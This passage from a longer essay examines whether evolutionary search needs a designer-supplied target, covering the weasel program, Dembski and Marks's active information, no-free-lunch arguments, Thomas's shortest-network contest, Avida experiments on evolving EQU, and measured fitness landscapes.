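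Pavlogiannis describes another search that takes polynomial time, in which the sequence again consists of blocks. The blocks are independent, each is about as long as the logarithm of L, and each stays fixed once it is right. With a four-letter alphabet, filling a gap of log₄ L positions takes only about L draws. For a sequence of 1,000 letters, that gap is about five positions.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Wilke (2014) argued that the exponential times come from assuming flat valleys around the peaks, and that the regeneration process amounts to the tautology that evolution succeeds wherever the landscape allows it to. He is right that the times depend on the flat valleys. Chatterjee and colleagues can partly defend the assumption, because flat ground can stand in for rugged ground, where low peaks would hold a population back even longer.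 But their method counts the whole slope of a sufficiently high peak as part of the target, so the search would be fast if such slopes reached as far as typical random sequences.

The theorems therefore depend on how close a sequence must be to a working one before selection favours getting closer, and that distance cannot be derived mathematically. Wilke cites evidence that it is sometimes short, including an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. He considers the main open problem to be how close different high-fitness forms are to each other in genetic sequence.

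## The objection that the target already contains the answer

All these run times take the scoring rule as given, but the most persistent complaint about the weasel program is that this rule already contains the answer. The program compares every copy with METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, so the phrase is in the computer before the first generation, and breeding only copies it out. *Target?* (2006), a post by Dave Thomas on Panda's Thumb, quotes a creationist who calls the outcome "rigged".

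Stephen Meyer of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, has made a sharper version of the complaint. A string with twelve correct letters is as meaningless as a string with three, yet the weasel program selects it. Meyer objects that the program rewards "proximity to future function" and not any function the string has now. A half-finished protein that does nothing gives an organism no extra offspring, however few changes the protein still needs. If Meyer is right, natural selection does not reward partial progress the way the program does.

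Dawkins had conceded much of this when he noted that evolution, unlike the program, has no "distant ideal target". He and his critics therefore agree that the weasel program was given its answer, but disagree about whether natural selection can favor partial progress without anyone arranging it.

Dembski argues that evolution does have targets. In *New Peer-Reviewed ID Paper* (Dembski 2010), he replied to a reader that all living things depend on certain fixed structures, such as the machinery that makes proteins, and that these "constitute targets". But he identified these targets by looking at what evolution had produced. The fact that all known life uses this machinery does not show that early life had to arrive at it.

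### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, proposed a way of measuring how much a scoring rule contributes. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and an assisted search with probability q, then

- the endogenous information, −log₂ p, is the difficulty of the problem for blind search;
- the exogenous information, −log₂ q, is the difficulty that remains with assistance;
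- the active information is the difference between them, log₂(q/p).

Their example is a lock with five dials and eight tries. Blind search opens it with probability 8 in 100,000, which is 13.6 bits of difficulty. If a thief knows that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits, so the hint provides 5 bits of active information. If the hint is false and the digits are all odd, the thief cannot succeed. Active information is negative whenever assistance makes a search less likely to succeed than blind search.

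Finding the weasel phrase by blind search has a difficulty of 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits. In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, the population geneticist Joe Felsenstein considers a version of the program that needs about 728 tries. (That is 28 × 26, the most needed to try the other 26 symbols one by one in each position.) Making 728 blind tries instead of one reduces the difficulty by log₂ 728, or 9.5 bits. The scoring rule accounts for the remaining 124 bits.

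The figure is 126 bits for the latching program and 120 bits for the population version, so the score accounts for nearly all of the program's success with either breeding method.

*Weasel Ware* extends the objection by showing how quickly a cleverer method could find the phrase if the score also marked which letters were right. A program could submit a string of all As, then one of all Bs, and so on, and would know the whole phrase after at most 27 queries. The same number would be enough to find every letter in the Library of Congress. The page also describes programs that rank strings by something unrelated to the phrase, such as the number of vowels. These programs have replication, mutation and selection, but they perform far worse. This is correct, and it shows that selection will not find a given target under every possible score.

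However, active information is only a speed-up on a logarithmic scale, where each extra bit doubles the search's chance of success. The definition doesn't require that anyone supplied anything, though the name suggests it. A commenter on Dembski's post pointed out that calling the outcome of any regular natural process the target yields a great deal of active information without anyone supplying it. Winston Ewert, a co-author of Dembski and Marks, replied that this only works if one knows the outcome beforehand, whereas evolution had to find unspecified ways for the deer to escape the lion.

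Ewert's reply deals with the trick, but some cases involve no trick. Díaz-Pachón and Marks (2021), in *Active information requirements for fixation on the Wright-Fisher model of population genetics*, extended the measure to the chance that a gene variant spreads through a whole population, with random drift alone as the baseline. In a population of 10,000 people, a new variant with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading to everyone. By the standard approximation, a variant that raises fitness by 1% has a chance of about 2%, or 400 times as high. The difference is 8.6 bits of active information, which comes from the variant's carriers having slightly more children.

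### The no-free-lunch theorem

Dembski's broader argument, in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, rests on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem covers algorithms that search a finite set of candidates, each of which can have any of a finite number of scores. An algorithm tests one candidate at a time, never the same one twice, and may use all the scores so far to choose the next. Averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates, every such algorithm has the same chance of finding a good candidate within a given number of tests as testing candidates in random order.

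Suppose each of the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 has a fitness of 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible landscapes. If a hill climber tests 00 and finds a fitness of 0, eight landscapes are still possible. The neighbouring string 01 has fitness 1 in four of them and fitness 0 in the other four, and the same is true of 10 and of the distant string 11. The hill climber has therefore learned nothing about where to go next, and on average no rule for choosing the next string can do better than another.

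In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2005) compares search under the no-free-lunch (NFL) theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down on a table. No order of turning over the cards is better than any other. He calls the theorem correct but banal.

Dembski applied the theorem to evolution. He argued that blind search has no realistic chance of finding the DNA of a complex animal. Häggström agrees, and puts the number of possible sequences up to the length of the human genome at about 10^1,800,000,000. By the theorem, no other algorithm does better than blind search on average, and natural selection is an algorithm. Dembski concludes that natural selection can succeed only if the fitness landscape happens to suit it, and that such a landscape needs a designer.

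Häggström rejects both halves of this argument. Averaging over all landscapes is the same as choosing each sequence's fitness independently at random. In such a landscape, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as harmful as assembling a new genome at random, which would almost certainly not produce a living creature. People are regularly born with new mutations and survive, so the real landscape is not like this. Similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström calls clustering, and this makes it worthwhile to search near the last success.

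On the question of a designer, Häggström points out that there is no special reason to expect natural laws to produce a uniform distribution, which is rarely a good model of a physical or biological system. Similar causes often have similar effects, in biology as elsewhere. Many single-letter mutations in humans have no detectable effect on fitness, which biologists attribute to the large share of human DNA that does not code for anything.

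Giving all landscapes equal weight when we do not know which one is real is a very strong assumption, and no observation could correct it. Dembski and Marks defend this uniform baseline by citing an eighteenth-century principle of Bernoulli's that events should count as equally probable in the absence of prior knowledge. Häggström answers with a thought experiment. Suppose that biologists measured the fitness of 1,000 pairs of neighbouring sequences, with the pairs far apart from one another, and found that the two members of a pair nearly always had almost the same fitness while the pairs differed widely. They would conclude that the landscape is clustered. Someone who began with equal weight on every landscape could not, because under that assumption the measured sequences carry no information about the others.

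Häggström also warns against some other arguments for not applying the theorem to evolution. The biologist H. Allen Orr argued that it does not apply when the landscape changes over time or when species evolve together. But Wolpert and Macready proved a version for changing landscapes, and Häggström sketches one for several species. The theorem does not apply to evolution because real landscapes are clustered.

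### The search for a search

In a further argument, Dembski and Marks accept that some searches do much better than blind search and ask where those searches come from. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks 2010) treats a search as a lottery over possible outcomes, with blind search as the lottery that gives every outcome the same chance. They then suppose that the lottery itself is drawn at random from all possible lotteries. On average, such a lottery gives the target exactly the same chance as blind search.

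Good lotteries are also extremely rare. With K outcomes, one of which is the target, the fraction of lotteries that give the target a chance of at least q is (1 − q)^(K − 1). If the target is one square in a grid of 16, a blind guess has a 1 in 16 chance of finding it, but only one lottery in 32,768 gives it an even chance or better. For the weasel phrase, K is about 10^40, so the fraction is roughly (1/2)^(10^40). Finding a good search at random is therefore much harder than finding the target. If someone proposes a process that produces good searches, the same question applies to that process, and so on without end. On his website, Marks concluded that this regress points to an intelligent designer as the "ultimate information source".

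Felsenstein and Tom English do not dispute the mathematics of this line of argument. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), a post on The Panda's Thumb, Felsenstein says that the average search is poor "only because so many irrelevant and downright crazy searches are included". Many of these searches ignore fitness, and others favour genotypes with low fitness. No population of reproducing organisms behaves like that, because genotypes with higher fitness leave more offspring by definition. Among searches that living things could carry out, the chance of success is much higher. Felsenstein and English add that the laws of physics make fitness landscapes smoother than random ones, because most things interact only weakly at a distance. Many genes therefore have little effect on one another, and a small change in genotype usually does not change fitness drastically.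 In his earlier post, Felsenstein compared this to moving a pebble in his back yard, which shifts a few leaves of grass but does not rearrange the trees and fences.

The reply to this objection depends mostly on the argument from physics. Felsenstein maintains that reproduction and fitness differences alone beat blind search even on a very rough landscape. That is true if blind search gets a single guess, since a population tests many genotypes and keeps the best. But by the no-free-lunch theorem, a population on a completely random landscape could not beat a blind search that tested the same number of different genotypes. It could do so only if the landscape had some smoothness.

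Ewert partly agreed. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015), another Panda's Thumb post, quotes him as accepting that weak long-range interactions should make landscapes "somewhat smoother than random chance" and so supply some active information. He doubted that this would be enough to account for biology, but admitted that he had no proof and added that Felsenstein had none either. He thought the smoothness in existing computer models came from their designers' purposes, not from anything like physics.

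This was a large concession, though not the complete surrender the post describes. If ordinary physics can supply active information, then its presence is not a sign of design, and the regress can end in the laws of physics. One can still ask why the laws are as they are, but Felsenstein answers that most evolutionary biologists will not be too worried by that question. He also notes that a designer who made the landscapes smooth would have left natural selection to do the rest, which is theistic evolution rather than intelligent design. Ewert did not concede how much active information physics supplies, and Felsenstein's argument does not settle that. Because interactions at a distance are weak, most genes can probably change without upsetting the others, but this gives much less reason to expect the same within a single protein, whose parts are packed closely together.

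### Thomas's shortest networks

The dispute over whether a programmer must put in the answer had a more practical side in 2006. It centred on Thomas's search for the shortest network joining a set of fixed points, which mathematicians call Steiner's problem. The lines of the network may meet at extra junctions anywhere on the plane. (Self-copying programs that evolved logic functions are another common reply to the charge, and Dembski's side has called those rigged too.)

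In the version with five fixed points, each candidate network is a string of 62 characters. Two characters give the number of extra junctions (up to four), 24 give their coordinates, and 36 record which points are joined. The program starts with about 2,000 random strings, then mutates and recombines them over a few hundred generations, favouring those with lower scores. The score is the total length of the lines, or 100,000 if any fixed point is left out. Nothing in the score refers to the number of junctions, their positions or the angles between the lines.

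The shortest network has a length of 1,212 units, and the program found it in about one run in 200. The other runs ended in one of a dozen or so designs that Thomas calls MacGyvers, after the television hero known for improvising. One of them, which came up in 9% of runs, has a length of 1,217 and two extra junctions, while the shortest has three. The two lengths are so close that selection barely favors the shorter network, and getting from one design to the other would take many changes. The program stopped at local peaks, as a hill climber would. If the answer had been hidden in the scoring rule, it's hard to see why the program would miss it in almost every run.

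Salvador Cordova, a software engineer who wrote for Dembski's blog, insisted that Thomas's code already contained the answer. He compared the scoring rule to a T-shirt with a bull's-eye, arguing that someone who fires a paintball at the shirt can hardly claim he wasn't aiming at the wearer. Thomas published the code and, on 14 August 2006, challenged readers to find the shortest network for six fixed points within a week.

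Thomas had chosen the six points expecting the answer to be a pair of bowtie shapes with a total length of 1,839. An overnight batch of 300 runs had produced several shorter networks, the best of which had the two bowties twisted and joined in the middle. Thomas reports that fifteen people sent in the correct network and that two independent genetic algorithms also found it. Another fifteen sent in MacGyvers. Cordova's best entry was the second-shortest design. *ID Movement Still Stymied By Genetic Algorithms* (Thomas 2020) gives the number of correct solvers as "dozens" rather than fifteen.

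The result answers the claim that a programmer must know the solution, because Thomas had expected a different one. It does not show that evolution is cleverer than people, since fifteen people solved the problem. Cordova's image of the T-shirt is right in one sense, because the six points and the rule that shorter is better determine the answer, as an equation determines its solutions. But the answer still has to be found, and Cordova did not find it despite having the code.

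Cordova had also written a program meant to show that Thomas's method was a trick. It added up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, supposedly without being given the answer. Thomas showed that its scoring drove the candidates towards the fixed list 251, 252, 253 and so on up to 750, which the program then added up and doubled to get 500,500. The scoring therefore fixed the answer in advance, which is what critics accuse the weasel program of doing.

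Ewert, Dembski and Marks replied in 2012 that Thomas had supplied active information, pointing to a line of his code that gave every network in the starting population at least two extra junctions. This is a real hint, because a network without junctions is a poor place to start, but it doesn't specify where the junctions go or which lines meet there. They also describe the "Darwinist claim" as the view that natural selection can solve any biological problem it faces. Thomas answers that this ignores extinction.

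In 2014 Ewert added that the problem was easier than it looked, since a random network will often connect all the points and the only difficulty is shortening it. Thomas replied that the finished network is irreducibly complex, because it no longer connects all the points if any line is removed. The biochemist Michael Behe used this term for systems that stop working when they lose any one part, and argued that gradual evolution could not build them. Thomas is right about the finished network, but Ewert is right that it was easier to reach than it looked. Two of the three random starting networks that Thomas illustrates already connect every point, so the program had a working network to shorten from the outset. His program is good evidence that a score can lead to an answer that nobody entered, but not that selection can cross a large unrewarded gap, because the program did not have to cross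 one.

The program gets its partial credit from geometry. If a junction moves by a small distance d, each line that ends there becomes longer or shorter by at most d, so a small move never changes the score by much. This is true of any points on a plane, so Thomas didn't have to arrange it. Changes to the list of connections can change the score much more. Cutting one line can raise it from about 1,200 to 100,000, which may partly explain why runs got stuck.

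Thomas objects to another of Dembski's measures, complex specified information, which requires a result to have 500 bits of improbability. Dembski calculates the improbability for the process that produced the result. A network that the program finds once in 200 runs therefore has fewer than 8 bits, and the weasel phrase has none, because the weasel program always reaches it. A 500-bit result is one that its process produces only about once in 10^150 attempts. By this definition, no process can regularly produce complex specified information, so we learn nothing about evolution from its failure to do so.

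### Where a useful score comes from

Even after all these replies, the objection is right that selection needs partial credit and that not every score gives it. In *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast ID the Future, Dembski was still arguing that a search only redistributes existing information. If this means that a search succeeds because of regularities in its surroundings, it is true, and few biologists would deny it. Engineers find the same thing. According to *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?*, evolutionary algorithms usually give satisfactory results only after a great deal of adjustment.

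The correlation between a score and nearby improvement can come from a programmer (as in the weasel program), from geometry (as in Thomas's program), or from physics and chemistry (as in a cell). Its strength has to be measured in each case. Häggström notes in a footnote that clustering does not guarantee that evolution can climb the high peaks. A landscape can be smooth almost everywhere and still have a wide flat stretch in front of the one structure that matters.

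The theorem also has a machine learning version. Dembski and Marks quote the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer, who in 1994 compared a learner that beats chance without specific information about its problem to "a perpetual motion machine". Suppose a neural network has learned to label 1,000 pictures as cat or dog and then has to label one more. Only two ways of labelling all 1,001 pictures agree with the first 1,000 labels, one with the last picture as a cat and one with it as a dog. If both are equally likely, no training method can do better than a coin toss.

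In practice networks do far better than that, because real labels are not random. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues explained this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Only a tiny share of possible data is simple in this sense. There are 2^1,000 ways of labelling 1,000 pictures, but fewer than 2^900 programs shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 10^30 can be shortened by more than 100 bits. They argued that real data sets are mostly of this rare kind, and that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. Networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and language models tended to produce simple sequences even before training, when their weights were random.

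This preference helps explain why one general training method works on so many problems without being given the answers to new cases. It does not ensure that training will find every simple pattern. The rule for the silent combination lock is short, since it only names ten digits, but a thief who has nine of them right gets no sign that he is close.

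## Evolving a complex function in digital organisms

Meyer complained that the weasel program rewards closeness to a future function, whereas natural selection can reward only what an organism does now. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues avoided this fault in an experiment described in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, a platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. A program earned extra time only for functions it could already perform. The hardest of these, EQU, takes at least about twenty instructions. They compared how often EQU evolved with and without rewards for simpler functions.

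Avida is the most widely used software for research of this kind, according to *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (2023).

### How Avida works

An Avida organism is a loop of instructions, chosen from a set of 26, that a simulated processor executes in order. Some instructions read input or write output, some move numbers between storage slots, and some copy the organism's genome, one instruction at a time. When an organism divides, its offspring takes over the parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, and whatever lived there dies. An organism's fitness is therefore how fast it reproduces.

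In the 2003 experiment, each population began as 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of these did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and each copied genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. A copy of the ancestor thus carried 0.225 mutations on average. The populations evolved for about 15,900 generations, measured at the ancestor's replication rate.

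The organisms receive strings of 32 bits as input. An organism that outputs the correct result of a logic function gets its energy, and so runs, faster by a fixed factor. The only logic operation in the instruction set is NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs have a 1 and gives 1 everywhere else. An organism has to build every other function by chaining NANDs together with instructions that store and move the intermediate results. The reward doubles with each additional NAND that a function needs:

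| Functions | Fewest NAND operations | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU gives a 1 wherever the two inputs agree. Four NANDs are enough for XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the inputs differ, and a fifth inverts that result to give EQU. An organism earns the reward for each function only once, and the rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions gets energy 2^25 (about 34 million) times as fast as one that performs none.

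An output that matches EQU in 31 of its 32 bits receives no reward, whereas the weasel program rewards each correct letter. Partial progress towards EQU is rewarded only if the instructions involved also perform some other function.

No single mutation in the ancestor produces any of the nine rewarded functions, and AND takes at least nine instructions in the right order, according to *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024). The 35 blanks presumably helped, since mutations can change them without damaging the organism's ability to copy itself.

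### EQU with and without the simpler functions

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards, and in none of 50 when only EQU did. The populations without intermediate rewards failed even though they tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million in the other group. They tested more because their genomes tended to stay smaller and they reproduced faster. Both figures are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions.

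The size of the unrewarded gap explains why more attempts did not help. Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program for EQU by hand, probably the shortest possible. Three of its instructions were already in the ancestor, so 16 mutations could in principle have produced EQU. Hitting 16 particular instructions at once has a probability of 1 in 26^16, or about 1 in 4 × 10^22. Many other arrangements also compute EQU, which makes the real odds better than that, but evidently not good enough for 21.5 million attempts. (A result of none in 50 does not mean that the chance is zero. It is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%.)

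In another set of runs, one or two of the eight simpler functions were not rewarded. There are 36 ways to choose which, and ten populations evolved under each. EQU appeared at least once under all 36 regimes and in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34%. Lenski and colleagues call this only slightly below the 46% found when all eight were rewarded. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08), but it may well be real. No particular simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, as long as most of them were. They did not report runs with three to seven of the rewards removed, so we cannot tell from this experiment how sparse the rewards can become before EQU stops evolving.

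The 23 successful populations reached EQU by very different routes. EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps, counting as a step each birth on the direct line of descent in which the offspring's genome differed from its parent's. The parents of the first EQU performers could already carry out four to eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven, but none of these functions was present in all the parents. The last step to EQU was a single mutation in 19 populations and a double mutation in four.

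### One lineage step by step

Because Avida can record every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace one successful population back to its ancestor without gaps. EQU appeared at step 111, a little over a quarter of the way through the run. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Thirteen of the beneficial steps produced a logic function that the parent lacked, and six of those thirteen swapped a simpler function for a more complex one.

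Fifteen of the 18 harmful steps reduced fitness by less than about 3% and may have spread with a beneficial mutation that arose soon afterwards. Two reduced it by more than half. One of these disrupted copying, and the next mutation on the line of descent, at a distant site in the genome, repaired the damage. The other came at step 110 and destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, and one of them produced the offspring that could perform EQU.

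Lenski and colleagues tested whether the loss at step 110 was a coincidence by reversing that mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU. EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary, at least in that genome. The final mutation also did some harm, because it destroyed AND. Losing NAND and AND divided the organism's reward by eight, but gaining EQU multiplied it by 32, so the organism was about four times better off than two steps earlier, apart from any change in copying speed.

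Five of the 23 populations had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU appeared. In three of them, reversing that mutation eliminated EQU. In 20 of the 23, the mutation that produced EQU would itself have lowered fitness if EQU had earned no reward.

Lenski and colleagues then took the first organism in the lineage to perform EQU and replaced each of its 60 instructions with a blank, one at a time. Replacing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor, and 26 of the other 27 had evolved before any organism in the lineage performed EQU. Twenty-two of the 35 also served simpler functions, so selection had kept many of them for those. A single mutation produced EQU because the other 34 instructions were already in place.

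### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

The EQU program fits Behe's definition of irreducible complexity, since removing any one of 35 parts stops it from working. Behe told the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that there was "precious little real biology in this project" and that real genetic sequences would have been more persuasive than computer programs. In The Panda's Thumb's *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004), Richard Hoppe notes that Behe's own standard example of irreducible complexity is a mousetrap, which isn't biological either.

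Lenski and colleagues expected the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by studying a function that organisms could build from simpler useful ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires precisely this, and that the complex function, EQU, never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded. Dembski replied that the simulation "presupposes the very point at issue" because it assumes that complex systems can always be built up from simpler working ones. Hoppe responded that the experiment did not assume this and only tested whether evolutionary mechanisms could build a complex function from simpler ones.

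Hoppe is right about what the experiment needed. It refutes the general claim that stepwise selection cannot produce a system that fails when any part is removed, since one counterexample is enough. The rewards also did not contain the solution, because they specified the output of EQU but not the instructions that produce it. But Dembski is right that Avida cannot show whether the parts of a particular protein machine were useful earlier. The experimenters chose to reward the simpler functions, and finding out whether simpler functions also give cells an advantage requires evidence from cells.

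In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2009) treated the same graded rewards, which they call a stair step, as a source of active information. They found that Avida does worse without them, which agrees with the comparison of 23 populations to none. They also found that a simple evolutionary strategy could reach the target with far fewer instructions than Avida, using only the knowledge available to Avida. This is a fair criticism of Avida's efficiency, but Lenski and colleagues were studying how a complex function evolves, not looking for the quickest way to compute one. The faster method is itself evolutionary, so its success hardly counts against cumulative selection.

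A better objection is that the rewards are unrealistically large. Avida's default settings at least double an organism's fitness for each new function, and few mutations in nature have a benefit close to that size. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, reduced the rewards. All the functions routinely evolved at the default settings, but only half evolved when the benefit was about 20% per function. At about 7.5% or less, no new functions evolved, and populations lost those they already had.

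The error threshold that limits the weasel program is probably part of the explanation. In the 2003 study, the median EQU program needed 28 instructions. At an error rate of 0.25% per instruction, about 7% of its copies would lose the function to substitutions alone, so selection could barely maintain EQU if it raised fitness by only 7.5%. The simpler functions need fewer instructions, but insertions and deletions damage them too. If this explanation is right, the smallest benefit that selection can maintain depends on how accurately organisms copy themselves. Cells copy each letter of DNA far more accurately than Avida copies an instruction, so they can keep much smaller gains. Nelson and Sanford's result is a good reason not to use Avida to estimate how long real evolution takes, but it does not mean that small benefits are useless in nature.

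### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

The three populations in which EQU depended on a harmful mutation received the most attention. In *Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity*, Barton and Zuidema (2003) questioned how general the finding was. A population of only 3,600 will pick up some harmful mutations by chance, and because the organisms are asexual, a harmful mutation can also spread along with a good one in the same genome. More importantly, a mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s survives for only about 1/s generations, so the second mutation that rescues it must arrive within that time. At a mutation rate of 0.25% per instruction, this happens often enough to matter. Barton and Zuidema thought it unlikely in most real organisms, whose mutation rates at each site are low.

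Lenski and colleagues had pointed out that some organisms have more mutations per genome than Avida's 0.225 and others fewer. Avida's rate per genome is unremarkable, but its genomes are so short that the rate per site is very high, and the rate per site determines how soon a particular second mutation occurs. Barton and Zuidema nevertheless mention some biological cases, such as folded RNA, in which bases on different parts of the strand pair up. A change to one base is harmful until its partner changes to match. The sequences of related species show that such paired changes have happened.

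In *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010), Arthur Covert tested the role of harmful mutations by running evolution in Avida with them switched off. Before each mutant entered the population, Avida ran it on a separate test processor and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation was harmful, the program either restored the parent's genome or tried other mutations, up to a hundred times, until it found a permitted one. Restoring the genome lowers the effective mutation rate, while trying again increases the share of lethal mutations. Covert therefore used several variants, including one that also replaced lethal mutations and two that left alone any mutation that reduced fitness by less than 1%. Each treatment had 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms, which evolved for about 45,000 generations.

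The ordinary populations, with harmful mutations allowed, ended up significantly fitter than those in all five restricted treatments. The variant without harmful or lethal mutations, a strict hill climber that never takes a step down, also did worse. Protecting every correct letter speeds up the weasel program, where each letter counts independently. But in Avida the value of an instruction depends on the others around it, so a ban on losses blocks some routes to better genomes.

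*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) reports the main comparison and some further tests. Letting organisms recombine their genomes did not remove the long-term benefit of harmful mutations. Substantially raising or lowering the mutation rate reduced or eliminated the benefit, which supports Barton and Zuidema's doubt about organisms with much lower rates. When the program blocked neutral mutations instead, the populations partly made up for the loss by using pairs of mutations in which the second compensated for the first.

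Harmful mutations rarely became useful, even in these favourable conditions. In a blog post about the study, Covert reports that later mutations turned only 36 of them into an advantage across the 50 populations. To test whether each had mattered, the researchers started some new populations from organisms that carried the mutation and others from its immediate predecessor, and blocked all further harmful mutations. Eleven of the 36 were necessary for the population's continued evolution, or about one per 200,000 generations counted across all the populations. Since eleven mutations can have helped at most eleven of the 50 populations, they may not account for the whole difference in fitness, and some of it could come from the side effects of blocking mutations.

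In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) found similar reversals in simulated populations of RNA molecules that copy themselves asexually. Harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as beneficial ones without hindering progress, partly because mutations that were harmful at first became advantageous as they spread.

### Mutations that make a later innovation likelier

If a step matters only for what it makes possible later, one can measure how much it changes the odds of later success. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) did this in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* by restarting evolution many times from successive ancestors of a successful organism.

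Their organisms had to follow a path by choosing the right move at each point. One number signalled a left turn and another a right turn, but the numbers were different for each organism, so it could not inherit them and had to learn them during its life. Each correct move raised fitness by 25%. After 250,000 updates (about 3,600 generations), 16 of 200 populations had evolved learning. In 140 others, the organisms relied on the simpler strategy of assuming that every turn went the same way and backing up after each mistake.

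Ferguson and Ofria took four lineages that had evolved learning and restarted evolution 50 times from every fiftieth step of each. They then restarted from every single step in the stretch where the proportion of restarts that evolved learning rose most. The proportion was 8% for restarts from the original ancestor. In each lineage, one step raised it by 36 to 64 percentage points, but learning did not appear until 8 to 91 steps later.

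These four steps did not stand out when they happened. Two were neutral, one was beneficial and one was harmful. The harmful one had the largest effect. The organism had compared the signals for left and right with a test that worked only when the left number was smaller, and this mutation replaced it with a test that did not depend on which was smaller. At first this eliminated the organism's limited learning. Six steps later another mutation combined with it, and fitness rose well above its earlier level.

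One lineage also gained potential and then lost it. A neutral mutation at step 432 raised the proportion above 50%, but by step 480 it had fallen back to 20%. The genome at step 432 contained a section that stored the number for a left turn, which would have been useful for learning. The organism was not using this section yet, so selection did not preserve it, and later mutations broke it up. Another mutation, at step 484, raised the proportion to 92%, and learning eventually evolved in that lineage.

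Four lineages are a small sample, and Ferguson and Ofria picked them from the successful populations, three of them because they were the shortest. With only 50 restarts per step, each percentage also has a standard error of up to seven points. The method adds a bias too, which Escondo and Ferguson measured in *Summarizing Populations* (2026) with over 170 million restarts on small artificial fitness landscapes. Restarting from organisms on the winning line of descent consistently gave a higher chance of success than restarting from the whole population of the same generation. In a real population, a new mutant has to survive among competitors before it can influence anything, but in these restarts it starts with no competitors. This matters most for the harmful mutation that raised the chance of success by 64 points, because its carriers in the original population had to compete with fitter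 relatives until the compensating mutations arrived.

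## Measured fitness landscapes and the paths open to selection

In Avida, the experimenters chose which simpler functions to reward. Nobody makes that choice in living cells, so biologists have to measure whether each step towards a better gene brings an advantage. They build every combination of a small set of mutations and test each one. Selection can usually follow only a small share of the routes to any particular genotype, but that share does not determine how often a population reaches a good genotype. In the landscapes measured so far, the chance of reaching one ranges from about one in ten to nearly certain.

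### How mutations interact

Epistasis matters most to selection when one mutation determines whether another helps or harms. Suppose a gene can acquire two mutations, A and B, and the unmutated gene has a fitness of 1.

| Interaction | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Orders in which every step raises fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No epistasis | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | A then B, B then A |
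| Magnitude epistasis | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | A then B, B then A |
| Sign epistasis | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | B then A |
| Reciprocal sign epistasis | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | None |

An accessible path is a series of single mutations, each of which raises fitness. With sign epistasis, mutation A lowers fitness on its own but raises it once mutation B is present, so the only accessible path starts with B. With reciprocal sign epistasis, each mutation lowers fitness on its own, so the unmutated gene is a local peak even though the double mutant is much fitter.

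A landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022), in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, credit this result to Poelwijk and colleagues (2011). Between any two peaks, there is a route whose lowest point is as high as possible. If X is the lowest genotype on that route, the genotypes just before and after it, Y and Z, are both fitter than X. If Y and Z differ from X at the same site, they are neighbours and the route could skip X. If they differ from X at different sites, there is a fourth genotype, W, with both changes. W must be less fit than X, because otherwise a route through W would have a higher lowest point. Y and Z are therefore both fitter than X and W, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

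The converse does not hold, because a third mutation may offer a way around the dip. Saona and colleagues worked out the minimum number of such interactions needed for a given number of peaks.

### How biologists measure a landscape

Judging whether a path is accessible requires the fitness of every genotype along it. Biologists call a landscape combinatorially complete if it includes all combinations of the chosen mutations. Five mutations give 32 combinations and fifteen give 32,768. Nine DNA positions with four possible letters each give 262,144.

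For the larger sets, biologists usually make DNA with every combination, put one version into each cell, grow all the cells in a single culture and sequence the DNA before and after. A version whose share of the culture has grown is fitter than one whose share has shrunk. Some studies measure a stand-in for fitness, such as how tightly a protein binds its partner.

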